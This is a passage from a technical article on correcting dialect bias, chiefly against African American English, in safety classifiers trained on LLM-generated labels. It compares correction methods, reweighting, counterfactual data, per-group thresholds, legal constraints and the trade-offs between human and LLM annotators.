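In the example of 1,000 posts, the judge flags 36% of AAE posts. If the human labels in a typical sample average 0.16 lower than the judge's, the corrected share is 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20, which is right. But the 16 wrongly flagged posts are still labeled "harmful", except for any that were in the sample. The correction shows how many labels are wrong, but not which ones. A classifier learns from the individual labels, so it learns the same bias as before.

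Design-based supervised learning, another method that Baumann and colleagues tested, gives each text a corrected value. Suppose an LLM wrongly flags ten similar posts, labeling them 1 instead of 0. Each post has a 10% chance of human review, and a person reviews one of them. The nine unreviewed posts keep the value 1, and the reviewed post gets 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.1 = −9. The average is 0, which is correct for the ten posts together.

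Training a classifier on these values could work if the classifier treated all ten posts alike. But the usual training loss has no lower limit when the label is −9, so a classifier that can tell the tenth post from the others can keep reducing its loss by pushing its estimate for that post towards zero, while still learning to flag the other nine.

A human sample is more useful for training if the developer uses it to measure error rates in each dialect. In the example, 20 of the 36 flagged AAE posts are harmful, so the developer could give all 36 a soft label of 0.56 instead of 1. This would stop the classifier from learning to be certain about them, but it would also weaken the labels on the 20 harmful posts.

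The sample has to be large enough in each dialect. To estimate a false positive rate of 20% to within 5 percentage points, a developer needs about 250 harmless AAE posts. These make up 8% of the posts in the example, so a random sample would need about 3,100 posts. Sampling AAE posts separately would require far fewer.

### Balanced data and reweighting

Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, reduced bias without retraining the biased classifiers. They took the 34 scores that three existing classifiers together gave each text and trained a small model to turn them into new scores for four kinds of harm. They then changed the small model's training data in two ways.

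The first was to balance the groups. An LLM rewrote texts that mentioned one group to mention others, for example turning "My Muslim friend went to mosque" into "My Hindu friend went to temple". Each new version kept the original's label. A second LLM looked for versions that no longer made sense or might need a different label, and after a manual review the team removed 43 of about 16,000 prompts.

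The second change added more training examples from the groups on which the model performed worst. For harmless texts, the researchers calculated each group's average score, *L*, and drew extra examples in proportion to e^(β*L*). With β = 10, a group with an average score of 0.3 gets about 7.4 times as many extra examples as one with an average of 0.1. For harmful texts, *L* is 1 minus the average score, so groups with more missed harm get more extra examples.

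To measure the effect, they calculated the average counterfactual variance (ACV):

ACV = (1/*N*) Σ Var(*C*ᵢ),

where *C*ᵢ is the set of scores for all versions of text *i*, and *N* is the number of such sets. A classifier that gives every text the same score has an ACV of zero and is useless, so the researchers also measured AU-PRC, which combines precision and recall across all thresholds.

| Harm | Change in ACV | AU-PRC on the original test set | AU-PRC on the balanced test set |
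|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | −66.2% | −1.8% | +13.9% |
| Violence | −61.9% | −0.1% | +12.8% |

(The text of the paper gives the last two gains as 13.7% and 11.0%.)

This is a large improvement for a small loss of accuracy on the original data. ACV exaggerates it somewhat because variance is based on squared differences. A 66% fall in variance is a fall of about 42% in the typical spread of scores. The study doesn't report false positive rates, so we can't tell how many fewer harmless texts an operator would block. The result also depends on the weight given to the extra harmless examples. ACV on harmless text rose about twentyfold at a weight of 0.01 and fell by 30% at a weight of 1.

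Copying labels between versions of a text makes the labels equal across groups, but it also copies errors. If a labeller wrongly marks a text about Muslims as harmful, the versions about Hindus and Christians get the same wrong label. The small model also depends on the classifiers whose scores it combines. Sturman and colleagues warn that it may become much less accurate if all the useful scores are biased, because combining scores does not correct errors they share.

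They tested only English texts that named a group. A developer could try the same idea on dialect by having an LLM label the SAE version of a post and giving an AAE version the same label. The classifier would then train on many pairs in which dialect doesn't change the label. Speakers of AAE would have to check that the rewritten posts sounded natural and kept their meaning. The warnings, placeholders and extra loss term that Li and colleagues tried are less promising, since none worked on every task.

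### Thresholds by language or group

An operator can also change the score at which the classifier blocks a text, without retraining the classifier. Separate thresholds for each language make sense when a classifier ranks texts well but gives higher scores in one language than in another, as Sabadin and colleagues' toxicity classifier did in Portuguese compared with French. The operator needs human-labelled texts in each language to set the thresholds, and must decide how to handle posts that mix languages.

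Separate thresholds for each dialect are harder to apply because the operator must detect the dialect of each post. Suppose a higher threshold for African American English (AAE) cuts the false positive rate from 20% to 2%, but the detector recognises only 70% of AAE posts. The false positive rate across all AAE posts is then 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%. The higher threshold also lets through more real abuse written in AAE, some of it aimed at other speakers of the dialect. People could also imitate the dialect to get abuse past the filter.

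Thresholds based on a user's race also raise legal problems. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans using different cut-off scores for different races in employment tests, even to offset a test's bias. The ban doesn't cover content moderation, but it shows that American law can treat such a correction as discrimination. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data that reveals racial or ethnic origin. An operator that guessed users' race from their dialect could fall under those restrictions. Basing the threshold on the text alone reduces the legal risk but may not remove it, because dialect is closely linked to race.

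### Biased compared with what?

People's labels are biased too, so developers can rarely choose an unbiased labeller. Baumann and colleagues note that changing the guidelines alone can shift human labels substantially. The classifier that Sap and colleagues trained on human labels from 2017 wrongly flagged almost half of the harmless AAE tweets. If a classifier trained on LLM labels wrongly flagged 15% of harmless AAE tweets and 5% of harmless SAE tweets, it would still be biased, but going back to the 2017 labels would be much worse.

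Older automatic tools may also be a poor alternative. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, LLM judges' average toxicity ratings differed from people's by 0.16 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 0.82 for Perspective and 1.03 for Detoxify, an open classifier. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older tools. Perspective, for example, estimates the probability that people will find a text toxic, which the researchers converted into a rating of how toxic the text is.

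Whether people or an LLM would do better depends partly on how many people the developer can afford. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) considers annotators who try to predict a group's judgement, and breaks their expected squared error into

bias² + γ*V* + (1 − γ)*V*/*k*.

Here *V* is the variance of one annotator's labels, γ is the share of that variance that the annotators have in common, and *k* is the number of annotators whose labels the developer averages. Suppose people's labels have a bias of 0.1, a variance of 1 and γ = 0, while an LLM's labels have a bias of 0.4 and a variance of 0.1. One person's expected error is 1.01 and the LLM's is 0.26, so the LLM is a better labeller than any one person. Averaging five people's labels reduces their expected error to 0.21, which is lower than the LLM's.

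Training a classifier on many people's labels is more like averaging their judgments than relying on one person, even if only one person labels each text, because random errors largely cancel out across similar texts. An LLM that makes fewer errors per text than a single person can therefore still produce a worse classifier if its errors repeat across similar texts.

Rao and colleagues paid about $2 per item, and at that rate $2,000 would buy 1,000 human labels. The developer could train on those alone, or could have people check 1,000 AAE posts that an LLM had marked harmful and then train on all the LLM's labels with these corrections. To choose between the two, the developer would have to train a classifier each way and count the false positives and missed harm in each dialect.

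People who speak the dialect should label the test set for this comparison. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLM judges accept wrong answers they would have given themselves, which inflates the scores of other models, especially those from the judge's own company. Some of the budget therefore has to pay for human test labels, even if that leaves less for training.
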